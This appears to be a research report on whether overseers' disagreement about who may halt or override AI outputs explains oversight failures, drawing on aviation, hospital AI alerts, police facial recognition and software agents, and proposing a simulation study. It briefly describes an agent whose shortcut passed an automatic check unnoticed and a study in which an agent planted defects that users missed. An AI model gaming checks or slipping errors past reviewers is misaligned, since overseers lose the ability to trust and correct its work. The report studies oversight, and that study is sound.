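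*TCAS RA not followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who had not followed 15 per cent of advisories. The most common reason, at 45 per cent, was that they could see the other aircraft. The 747's pilot over Japan also saw the other aircraft and did not follow the advisory. Some pilots may trust their eyes over the advisory, while others may be applying an older rule. Before the Überlingen accident, Germany's published guidance let pilots disregard an advisory if they had identified the other aircraft and judged that they did not need to change course. To tell these groups apart, a survey would have to ask pilots what they believe the rule is.

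The gap between 15 per cent in the survey and 58 per cent in the radar data also suggests that questionnaires may understate oversight failures. The radar study used a stricter standard, but pilots may also not realise or admit how often they respond incorrectly.

The aviation record suggests that hospitals and software companies need to settle who has authority, but that doing so may not change behaviour by itself. EUROCONTROL and the International Air Transport Association recommend regular simulator training with realistic scenarios that pilots don't know about in advance.

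### Disagreement about rank

Accidents can't show how teams with conflicting beliefs usually fare. Research on small groups helps somewhat, although most of it concerns status, which is how much respect each member receives from the others. Psychologists distinguish conflict over status from conflict over the task, personal differences, or how to divide the work.

*Disagreement About the Team's Status Hierarchy* (2010), a working paper, examines what happens when team members disagree about where each of them ranks. It covers the whole order, including people who think they rank third when their colleagues place them fifth, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied open contests for the top position. The paper presents such disagreement as an obstacle to coordination and performance.

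If two engineers each think they outrank the other, both may try to take charge of a misbehaving agent, which resembles an overlap in authority. If each thinks the other is senior, both may wait, which resembles a gap.

But rank is closer to informal influence than to permission, and disagreement about rank may do harm in other ways, for instance if people who feel undervalued stop making an effort. An engineer who mistakenly believes that only the team leader may halt an agent might not feel undervalued. So this research makes the third premise more plausible but does not show how large the effect would be for authority over AI outputs.

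A stricter hierarchy would not necessarily help. Researchers have found that hierarchy can make coordination easier but can also create conflict between team members. In the Tupolev's cockpit, a clear order of rank led the others to give little consideration to the one person who kept pointing to the correct advisory.

### Errors that overseers do not notice

Many failures happen before anyone has a reason to ask who may act. In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised trial called *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Neely (2026) summarises its results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

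The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally zero. In the last block, they also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58 per cent. Only six of the 48 (12.5 per cent) mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5 per cent) said so.

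If the system's answer was wrong in every case in the last block, the physicians departed from it more than half the time, because they answered more than half of those cases correctly. But they seem to have treated these as separate disagreements about individual patients, and most did not conclude that the system had failed. Someone who doesn't think the system has failed has no reason to halt or report it, whatever they believe about their authority to do so.

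Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. It did not improve their performance. In the last block they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, the difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that judging independently will be enough to catch a failing system.

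The trial covered one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and the system deteriorated far more abruptly than most would in practice. As Neely describes the task, the physicians also had no colleague to disagree with about authority. Their errors therefore show how often oversight might fail even if everyone knew who could act.

### Workload, automation bias and hindsight

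At Überlingen, too, the trouble started well before anyone received conflicting instructions. The Zurich controller was handling three aircraft from two workstations, on two radio frequencies. A delayed Airbus was approaching another airport, and a faulty backup phone line kept him from arranging its arrival. His colleague was resting, which managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had also disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

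BFU calculated that the controller should have told the Tupolev to descend at least a minute earlier. If he had, TCAS would have issued no advisory, and nobody would have needed to know which instruction took precedence. BFU names his late reaction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against the advisory as the two immediate causes of the accident. A clear rule about precedence might have prevented the collision, but a second controller at his desk might have prevented it too.

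Shared understanding in a broader sense was also missing in Zurich. Additional staff were in the control room that night, including a manager whose job was to support the controller. The controller had all the authority he needed, but he did not know what the additional staff were there to do or that help was available.

Automation bias is another explanation for oversight failures. It is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The EU AI Act*, a paper on compliance in healthcare, lists it among the biases that human oversight should reduce. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions against assuming that people will review AI outputs effectively and consistently.

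Automation bias and a mistaken belief about authority can look the same in a log. Suppose the hospital's log shows that two nurses started fluids after a false sepsis alert. One believed the alert, while the other thought it was wrong but believed she was not allowed to refuse. Better information about the alert's error rate might help the first nurse but would not help the second, who needs to know that she may override it. Researchers who rely on logs alone could attribute both cases to whichever cause they were studying. People can also make the opposite error, as the Tupolev's instructor did when he discounted a correct automated advisory.

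Accident reports can also exaggerate the role of authority, because investigators know the outcome. A conflict between two instructions looks obviously dangerous once the aircraft have collided, but BFU acknowledges that the decision to descend could reasonably have seemed correct from the instructor's point of view. Reports also cover only the cases that went wrong. In the survey of 3,800 pilots, 6 per cent of responses to advisories were in the opposite direction, and the pilots who reported them survived. If conflicting beliefs about authority are just as common on uneventful days as before accidents, finding them in an accident report is weak evidence that they caused the accident.

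### How much failure disagreement could explain

Even if all four premises hold, disagreement can cause a failure to stop a harmful output only if somebody notices the problem in time. This limits how many such failures it can explain. Let *n* be the share of harmful outputs that someone notices in time, and *q* the share of those for which the overseers disagree about who may act. Suppose that disagreement always prevents them from stopping the output, and that they always succeed when they agree. The failures then consist of the outputs nobody noticed, 1 − *n*, and those that people noticed but disagreed about, *nq*. The share of failures due to disagreement is

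*nq* / (1 − *n* + *nq*)

If overseers notice 40 of 100 harmful outputs and disagree about who may act on 30 per cent of those, 12 outputs are disputed. Together with the 60 unnoticed outputs, that makes 72 failures, 17 per cent of which are due to disagreement.

In reality, people sometimes settle a disagreement in time, and sometimes fail even when they agree. Suppose instead that they stop 90 per cent of the outputs they notice when they agree and 60 per cent when they disagree. They would then stop about 32 of the 100 outputs. If they always agreed, they would stop 36, so ending the disagreement would prevent only about 5 per cent of the failures. The table repeats both calculations for teams that notice more of the outputs.

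| Harmful outputs noticed in time | Failures due to disagreement if it always prevents action | Failures due to disagreement if people often settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 5% |
| 70% | 41% | 15% |
| 90% | 73% | 30% |

These inputs are invented, and no study has measured them for a team that oversees AI, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Clarifying who may act will prevent few failures in a team that misses most errors, and a study of such teams would probably find little connection between agreement and safety. Disagreement could be the main remaining cause of failure if a team notices nearly all errors.

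The calculation also assumes that beliefs about authority don't affect how carefully people check for errors. If nurses who think only doctors may question an alert check their patients less closely, the team will notice fewer errors. The table will then understate the harm that mistaken beliefs about authority can do, whether or not the nurses agree with each other.

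## What is known from teams that oversee AI systems

No published study appears to have measured agreement among members of an AI oversight team about who may act and compared it with the team's failures. The nearest evidence comes mostly from hospitals, where researchers have interviewed staff about AI alerts, tracked patient outcomes, and staged unsafe AI advice in a simulator.

Researchers seldom study how people oversee AI at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, describes most earlier research as conceptual or based on controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks. Proposals for better measurement leave out who has the authority to act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene,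 how much mental effort oversight takes, and how well things recover afterwards. A team using these measures might learn that it intervened late, but not that two of its members had been waiting for each other's permission.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital began using an AI system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department on 5 November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital built and introduced it. A model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour, and a separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. A nurse from the rapid response team, who also has duties elsewhere in the hospital, monitors the results on a tablet. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another seven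 were at high risk.

The hospital divided the work as follows.

| Step | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Phone the emergency department about every patient who has sepsis or is at high risk | The rapid response nurse |
| Confirm that the patient needs treatment for sepsis | The attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient's care |
| Carry out the tests and treatment | Emergency department staff |
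| Check that nothing has been left out | The rapid response nurse |

This rule is far more precise than a statement that decisions rest with the care team. To introduce it, the project team spent nearly a dozen hours a week in the last four weeks before the launch building relationships between rapid response nurses and emergency physicians, who had barely dealt with each other before. The nurses had in-person training that ended with a discussion of roles and responsibilities, while the physicians heard about the programme at faculty meetings and by email. If the two groups understood the rule differently, the difference in training could be one reason.

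For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians in early 2019. One nurse recalled that physicians had at first asked who was calling and whether it was about a lawsuit. They worried that they could be sued for malpractice if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. One physician remembered being unsure what it meant to put a patient into the treatment protocol, keep watching, or rule sepsis out. That physician had the authority to choose but did not know exactly what would happen after each choice, and a questionnaire only about who may decide would not have revealed this problem.

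The nurses quoted in the interviews seem to have had little doubt about who had the final say. One said that if a physician wasn't worried about sepsis, the nurse didn't argue, because the physician knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a computer screen. Another thought that telling a physician to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well", since the emergency staff didn't know the rapid response nurses or what they did.

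Both nurses would probably name the physician if an investigator asked who decides, but they gave different reasons for holding back. The first thought the physician was better informed, while the second expected her objections to be received badly, so she might keep quiet even when she was fairly sure the physician was wrong. High agreement at Duke about who decides could have hidden the loss of objections like the one Adam Hart made in Nevada. The interviews don't show that this ever harmed a patient.

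Elish and Watkins studied the same programme in *Repairing Innovation* and concluded that the nurses did much of the work of fitting it to the hospital. The nurses mediated between professions of different rank and thought carefully about how to present a risk score to a doctor. For example, Sandhu and colleagues report that nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided phoning just before a change of shift, and mentioned details from the patient's chart to prove that they had read it. These ways of gaining informal influence may have made the official division of authority work better than it would have with less tactful nurses, so another hospital that copied only the written workflow could get worse results.

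Nurses also delayed some calls. The model predicted sepsis well within the first hour after a patient arrived, but nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the medical record because they felt uncomfortable judging a patient on so little. One said that when a physician was busy with an emergency, it could take an hour or two to get through. These delays seem to come from lack of confidence and workload, not from disagreement about authority. But the four steps don't settle whether anyone else may confirm that a patient needs treatment when the physician can't be reached. A survey could have checked whether nurses and physicians agreed on this.

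The hospital did learn of one communication weakness from its staff. At first, the rapid response nurse phoned a charge nurse in the emergency department about unfinished treatment and relied on her to tell the bedside nurse. The hospital later had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. It also began using an electronic record feature that identifies the physician covering each patient. After the interviews, it stopped requiring calls about patients for whom physicians had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment. Each change altered who had to do what, so a correct answer to a staff survey could be wrong a few months later. An investigator would need to score answers against the rule in force the week the survey was given.

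Duke measured the results of the team's work but not the team's beliefs about who may act on an alert. Its weekly reports counted patients and recorded how many received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. From March to August 2018, before the launch, 51 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis in the department received all three in time. A low figure after the launch could mean that nurses weren't calling, that physicians were dismissing good alerts, or that bedside nurses weren't getting the message.

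Sandhu and colleagues drew out beliefs in their interviews but did not score them, and could not have calculated agreement within a team. The 15 interviewees volunteered individually, four had helped to design the programme, and none was a bedside nurse or a junior doctor in the emergency department. If the hospital had asked everyone on a shift about the same few cases, it could have checked whether shifts whose staff agreed about who may act gave antibiotics sooner.

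### What surveys and interviews elsewhere asked

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes another hospital system, where the alert goes to the emergency nurse, who decides whether to involve a physician, a choice Duke's nurses did not have. The nurses in this study passed on about 55 per cent of the alerts to a physician, and those patients were more likely to receive antibiotics in time. But the nurses may have picked out the sickest patients, whom physicians would have treated quickly anyway.

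The other 45 per cent are harder to interpret. Some were presumably false alarms that a nurse correctly stopped. But a nurse would also have passed nothing on if they thought that the physician had seen the same alert, or that it wasn't their place to interrupt. The count of alerts can't distinguish good judgement from a mistaken belief about who must act. It would have helped to ask each nurse and physician who has to make sure that somebody assesses the patient.

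The closest thing to a numerical measure is a survey of 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025, reported in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*. About 27 per cent tended to trust AI too much, 41 per cent had balanced trust, and 32 per cent resisted it. The resistant nurses had the strongest intention to override alerts and the least psychological safety, meaning they felt least comfortable speaking up in their teams.

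This last result complicates the idea that fearful nurses obey alerts. Nurses who don't feel able to discuss a doubtful alert may plan to ignore it quietly. But all the answers came from one questionnaire at one time, so they can't show what caused what. Intending to override an alert is also different from believing it is allowed, and the published categories group nurses who think the rules allow them to override an alert with nurses who would do it in spite of the rules.

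In interviews, clinicians often discuss authority and blame together. Critical care nurses in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* thought the right to decide was inseparable from responsibility for the result. One argued that AI should not make such decisions because it can't bear responsibility. *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation* reports interviews with people in several professions, who often held conflicting views about their responsibilities. An emergency physician wondered whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer would answer for a bad outcome. Emergency nurses interviewed for *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* had moved from routine tasks to reviewing AI outputs, and the boundaries of their role had blurred.

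*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports that potential users of an AI tool for heart disease also disagreed about who should be responsible for its use. Most thought healthcare professionals should be fully responsible for using AI in medical decisions, but some cardiologists hesitated to accept responsibility for an algorithm they couldn't inspect. Others, mainly patients, suggested sharing responsibility between patients and professionals, or between professionals and developers.

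These interviews make it plausible that overseers hold different beliefs about authority. They can't show how often members of the same team disagree, because the interviewees were not answering as members of one team about the same case. Questions about responsibility also tend to concern what happens after an error, but an overseer facing an alert needs to know what she may do before an error occurs.

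### Stanford's alert to nurse and physician

Stanford Hospital tried using the Epic Deterioration Index, a model in its records software, to prompt discussions between nurses and physicians. Every 15 minutes, the model combines 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and the physician received the same automatic alert, which required them to meet briefly and go through a checklist. They had to consider preventive action, but no particular action was compulsory.

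*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) sets out a plan for introducing and evaluating the system. In the first stage, only physicians would receive the alert and start the response. In the second, nurses would receive the alert too, and either the physician or the nurse could start the response. This explicitly extends authority to nurses, and comparing the two stages could in principle show whether that helps. But any improvement might instead come from nurses receiving the alert.

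In a test on 6,232 hospital stays, only one in five patients above the alert threshold needed intensive care or the rapid response team within the next 6 to 18 hours, so a nurse and a physician had to be able to dismiss an alert as well as act on it. The checklist prompted them to agree on the likely reason for the patient's decline, any changes to care, and what to do if the patient got worse. The last item gives them a chance to decide, before the need is urgent, who may call for help.

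Holdsworth and colleagues criticised earlier evaluations for ignoring, among other things, whether team members share an accurate mental model of the patient's risk. They planned to interview about 20 staff and record who took part in the response and how long it took. Their plan was unusually thorough, but it focused on shared beliefs about risk and did not include a score for beliefs about authority.

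Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, later measured what happened to patients in the four units that adopted the system in 2021. They used the threshold as a substitute for a randomised trial. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is probably much like one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. The researchers fitted one line to the outcomes of patients below 65 and another to those above it, and measured the jump between the lines:

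effect of the alert = predicted rate just above 65 − predicted rate just below 65

The outcome was whether the patient needed the rapid response team, moved to intensive care, or had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The main analysis covered the 963 of 9,938 patients whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold. At the threshold, the intervention reduced the outcome rate by 10.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1. In a similar analysis of patients whose scores the clinicians never saw, the rate did not change significantly at the threshold, which suggests that the alert and the response to it caused the reduction.

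The result is promising but imprecise. Once Gallo and colleagues included patients more than nine points from the threshold, the confidence interval included zero. They found no significant effect on deaths in hospital, with an estimated reduction of 0.4 points and an interval from a reduction of 6.4 to an increase of 5.6.

Two parts of the outcome, calls to the rapid response team and transfers to intensive care, depend on staff decisions. The rate could fall because patients stayed healthier, or because a nurse and a physician who had just agreed on a plan were more willing to keep a patient on the ward. The second explanation isn't necessarily bad for patients, and there is no sign of harm in the figures for deaths. But an intervention that changes who feels entitled to call for help can change this outcome without changing anyone's health.

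Gallo and colleagues tested the model, the alert and the conversation as one package and could not tell which part worked. They did not measure what the nurses and physicians believed about authority, so the study can't show that better agreement prevented any emergencies. If researchers had asked each nurse and physician separately who may call the rapid response team, before and after some of the conversations, they would have learned whether the conversations brought those beliefs closer together. A conversation can also resolve a clinical disagreement without resolving the one about authority, particularly if the physician happens to agree with the nurse that day.

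### A nurse who argued for unsafe advice

In *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) had 38 intensive care physicians treat a mannequin in six simulated scenarios in Britain. The researchers controlled what both the AI system and a colleague recommended. Each physician chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw the AI system's recommendation. In two scenarios, the AI system's advice was unsafe because it suddenly recommended far too much or too little.

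Physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92 per cent if it includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion, which assumes the senior doctor would have rejected the advice. That is likely but untested. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for senior physicians. Much of the protection in the junior group therefore depended on someone being available to answer.

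In one of the two unsafe scenarios, a research team member playing the bedside nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe recommendation, but the nurse persuaded them to accept it.

Two of the 38 physicians changed their minds, or about 5 per cent, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be between 1 and 18 per cent. If the physicians had stopped unsafe advice at the usual rate, roughly six of the 38 would have been letting it through when the nurse spoke up, yet none switched to stopping it. Physicians who ignore a nurse's bad arguments may be just as likely to ignore good ones.

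The simulation shows that a colleague without the final say can affect whether unsafe advice is followed, but it doesn't show a disagreement about authority. The physician made the decision, and the two who gave way may have found the nurse's clinical argument convincing, or may have thought an experienced bedside nurse was entitled to a say over the dose. Festor and colleagues report what the physicians did and, from eye-tracking glasses, where they looked, but not who they thought was in charge.

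This second explanation is plausible because many of the physicians said during the briefing that they don't usually prescribe exact hourly doses. They set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the bedside nurse adjusts the dose within a reasonable range to reach it. The exercise therefore gave physicians a decision that nurses often make in real intensive care units. A short questionnaire before the first scenario about who may change the dose and who may reject the system's advice would have shown whether the two who gave way had different beliefs from the other 36. With only two such people, the comparison could have offered a clue but would not have been reliable.

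### An arrest that began with a facial recognition match

Police forces often have a rule that a facial recognition match is only a lead, which officers must follow up before they arrest anyone. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches, a crime he had not committed. A facial recognition search had linked a still from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. The document reporting the match warned that it was an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest.

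The police also showed a set of photographs that included Williams to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had watched the video but had not been in the shop during the theft. Since the software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, her choice added little independent evidence. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by such a line-up.

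Everyone involved may have agreed that a match was only a lead and still differed about what counts as following it up and who had to make sure it was done. A detective might expect the prosecutor to reject a weak case, while the prosecutor assumes the detective has already checked where the suspect was that day. Their actions are the only evidence of what they believed. Asking detectives, supervisors and prosecutors separately whether a match and a line-up are enough, and who must look for further evidence, might have exposed the weakness before the arrest. It might also have shown that they all shared the same mistaken view.

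### Software agents and their users

Responsibility for overseeing a software agent often falls on whoever is using it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent for ChatGPT, in which the company told users "you're always in control" and said they could interrupt at any point. Passi and Singh argue that such assurances make users the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise the agent properly. Companies that build agents decide which controls exist, and organisations that deploy them decide who has the time and permission to use those controls.

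Their argument draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine research. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

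At first, nobody in the laboratory asked who could reject the result, because nobody knew that anything was wrong with it. Reviewing an agent's work can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user may have full authority to halt an agent but no practical way of knowing when to do it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the current design of agents wears down the abilities that overseers need.

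Members of the laboratory did disagree about how much of the scientific method to include in their instructions to the agent. Rachel, who supervised the project, asked what the team would call cheating. This disagreement was about the standard an output has to meet, not about authority. But somebody has to decide which standard applies, and it may be less obvious who that is in a larger organisation.

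Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, order it to repeat its work, inspect its records, escalate a concern or challenge an output before anyone relies on it. This list would be a good basis for a questionnaire. The power to withdraw passwords is easy to overlook. An engineer who may halt an agent might not be allowed to withdraw its access to a database, and the agent could resume with that access when restarted. Passi and Singh infer the lack of authority from how users, builders and deployers work. They did not ask team members separately about each power and compare the answers.

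Guidance for agents tends to divide duties between organisations and say less about the people inside them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says developers should build ways for an agent to pause and ask for human input, and deployers should choose how closely people supervise it. If an agent passes work to other agents, the company that operates the layer coordinating them should oversee the whole chain. Two engineers at that company could both know this and still disagree about which of them may stop the chain.

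The same guidance would let an organisation relax its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible, but the rule about who must approve what will keep changing, and people who were on holiday or on another project may go on following the old one. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of this problem. In long projects that involve people and agents, written goals, plans and roles can stay the same while their meaning changes. A file may still name a statistician as the reviewer of an agent's code after she has moved to other work. The agent and her colleagues can read the file, but they won't learn from it that nobody is reviewing the code.

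Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research say a team should have shared expectations about, among other things, what to delegate, what needs review, and who should review it. They developed their framework from two studies of research teams and their own experience with agents. One study followed four members of a scientific team from March to June 2026 through interviews, chat records and five observed working sessions. These methods can reveal misunderstandings that no one would have thought to ask about in a questionnaire. However, the researchers did not score agreement on authority, and they say their framework has not yet been tested on new cases.

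Researchers might also be able to infer people's beliefs from their actions instead of asking them. Seo and colleagues (2021) used a statistical model to infer from people's actions in simulated healthcare scenarios whether team members had different mental models. The method needs a detailed description of the task and of how a person with each belief would behave. If it worked for beliefs about who may act on AI outputs, it could use the logs that software teams already keep, without interrupting anyone. Beliefs that lead to the same behaviour would still be hard to tell apart.

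### What developers ask their own staff

The companies that build the most capable AI systems face the same question about their own employees. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly addresses it. Developers who sign the code's safety and security chapter commit to defining who in the company oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks the most serious risks from their models. The code also lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk, including anonymous surveys which find that employees are comfortable raising concerns, know how to raise them, and understand the company's safety framework.

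Such a survey comes closer to measuring beliefs about authority than anything Duke or Stanford did, but it could easily miss a disagreement. An employee who says she understands the framework may be mistaken, and anonymous answers can't show whether teammates contradict each other. A company could fix both problems by describing a concrete case, such as a model that behaves strangely during training at night, asking who may stop the run, and comparing the answers within each team.

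## How the prediction could be tested

To test whether disagreement about authority predicts oversight failures, researchers need a score that reflects only beliefs about authority and a setting in which they know which AI outputs are wrong. Researchers have already tried most parts of such a study separately.

### Checking what the score measures

A measure is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. An investigator can start by asking the staff of one ward the same questions twice, two weeks apart. If nothing has changed, their answers should stay much the same. If the hospital then gives nurses permission to withhold fluids, answers about fluids should change, but answers about who may restart the software should not.

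An investigator should choose the scoring formula before seeing any results, and should ask team members about concrete cases rather than rely on how well they say they understand their roles. Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, had 60 student teams rate how different aspects of their teamwork were related, and scored the ratings by correlation and by distance. The two scores should have had a strong negative correlation, but it was only −0.18. The students' own ratings of how well they understood the team's roles were almost unrelated to either score (0.08 and 0.07).

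The score must also differ from measures of trust, cohesion (how attached members feel to the team) and general competence. A ward with skilled nurses who like each other may agree about authority and also stop more errors, without one causing the other. To find out whether the authority score adds anything, the investigator can calculate a partial correlation, which removes what another measure already explains:

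partial correlation = (*r*df − *r*dc × *r*cf) / √[(1 − *r*dc²)(1 − *r*cf²)]

Here *d* is disagreement about authority, *f* is oversight failures and *c* is weak cohesion. Suppose disagreement correlates at 0.30 with failures and 0.40 with weak cohesion, and weak cohesion correlates at 0.30 with failures. The partial correlation is then 0.18/0.87, or 0.21. Controlling for cohesion removes about a third of the apparent relationship, and a study would need more than twice as many teams to detect the remainder.

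### A simulation with planted errors

The study could use four-person teams from real hospital wards, each with a bedside nurse, a charge nurse, a physician and an informatics lead. Two or three weeks before the simulation, each member would separately answer the authority questionnaire for twelve cases. They would also complete short questionnaires on trust and cohesion, and a sepsis knowledge test.

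Answering the questions before the simulation may change how people behave in it. Blackwell et al., writing about survey experiments, cite research in which such effects lasted for weeks. But if people answer afterwards, the simulation may have changed what they believe. The investigator can have a randomly chosen quarter of the teams answer only afterwards, and check whether they behaved differently from the rest.

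The team then treats simulated patients in two sessions of two hours, while a simulated AI system issues 24 alerts, ten of which are wrong. Each wrong alert has the same roles, action and conditions as a case in the questionnaire, but concerns a different patient so that staff don't recognise it.

The closest precedent is the British intensive care simulation in which a scripted nurse argued for unsafe advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes its design more fully. Specialists who were not participants tried out the scenarios beforehand, and every physician saw a safe recommendation first, to establish some trust in the system. The physicians had no time pressure and made one decision per patient. A study of authority needs time pressure, because a team with unlimited time can settle its disagreements.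 It also needs real colleagues in every role, since an actor's beliefs about authority come from the script.

Teams may miss many of the planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and to 46 per cent among the most experienced. If a ward team misses most of the errors, researchers will learn little about who acts on them.

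The investigator can reveal five of the ten errors to one team member. For example, the laboratory could phone the bedside nurse to say that an alert used another patient's blood result. The team has to find the other five itself, and some should be easier to spot than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes planted a defect in its code. They readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, but often missed defects that passed the checks, even though they felt confident.

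Every error in the test must also leave the team enough time to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 reported incidents and separated those in which people had no timely chance to intervene from those in which an intervention or handover failed. Only the second kind could result from disagreement about authority.

| Outcome | How the investigator records it | Score that should predict it |
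|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone noticed | A private button that members press when an alert seems wrong, and what they say aloud | None, or only weakly |
| Whether anyone acted | The first attempt to override, delay, halt or escalate | Authority gaps |
| Time to intervention | Seconds from the first sign that someone noticed to the action that stops the output | Authority gaps and overlaps |
| Contradictory orders | Two members give instructions that nobody could follow together | Authority overlaps |
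| Unauthorised acts | An action that the hospital's rule doesn't allow that person to take | Low accuracy |

The right-hand column makes the test more demanding. If gaps predicted contradictory orders as accurately as they predicted inaction, the score would probably reflect poor teamwork in general.

The investigator should also count how often the team overrides correct alerts. A team that rejects every alert would stop every planted error but would be dangerous on a real ward.

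### Separating missed errors from authority problems

Gaube and colleagues use "error detection" for both identifying a fault and deciding whether to override the system. A study of authority has to separate the two. Suppose one team notices nine of the ten errors and stops six, while another notices five and stops all five. The first team stops more errors but lets through three that a member had noticed. The second lets through only errors that nobody noticed, so it needs to get better at spotting them. The main analysis should therefore include only errors that at least one member noticed, and measure whether the team stopped them in time.

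In *U SO CARE*, Zöllner, Sellmann and colleagues (2021) gave 96 teams of doctors a simulated ultrasound device during a resuscitation exercise. Forty-nine teams completed the first step, a correct diagnosis, but only 42 of these completed the second, a correct treatment decision. The other seven may have been unsure about the treatment, distracted, or waiting for somebody else to decide.

Teams tend to notice the easier errors, so the errors they notice are not a random sample. Beliefs about authority may also affect how hard people look for errors. The five revealed errors help because every team knows about them.

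### How many teams the study needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance, called 80 per cent power, of detecting a relationship that really exists. They also accept a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* gives the formula for a correlation *r*:

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) / *z*]² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5 per cent test and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power, and they add up to 2.80. For a correlation of 0.30, *z* is 0.310. Dividing 2.80 by 0.310 gives 9.03, and squaring that gives 81.5. Adding 3 and rounding up gives 85 teams. For a correlation of 0.20, *z* is 0.203, and the same calculation gives 194 teams.

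| Correlation to detect | Teams | People, with four per team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 47 | 188 |
| 0.30 | 85 | 340 |
| 0.20 | 194 | 776 |
| 0.11 | About 650 | About 2,600 |

One year of real failure records might show a correlation of only 0.11, because serious failures are rare. Planting errors avoids most of this problem.

Simulation studies are often smaller than the table requires. In *Effect of CRM team leader training on team performance and leadership behavior*, Fernandez Castelao, Boos and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 45 four-person teams to two kinds of training. A study with 45 teams would have only about an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. Investigators also have to allow for teams that drop out. If one team in ten does, they must recruit 95 to finish with 85.

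### Comparing a team with itself

A team may agree about who can halt the system but disagree about who can withhold fluids. The investigator can then test whether the team does worse in the situations where it disagrees. Comparing a team with itself controls for any competence or cohesion that affects all its decisions equally.

Situations also differ in difficulty. Suppose half the teams agree about situation 1 and disagree about situation 2, and the other half do the reverse.

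| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that agree stop the error | 90% | 60% |
| Teams that disagree stop the error | 75% | 45% |

Agreement raises the success rate by 15 percentage points in each situation. But the first half of the teams succeed 90 per cent of the time when they agree and 45 per cent when they disagree, which looks like a benefit of 45 points. The other half succeed 60 per cent of the time when they agree and 75 per cent when they disagree, so agreement seems to reduce their success. The analysis has to account for both the team and the situation to find the 15-point benefit.

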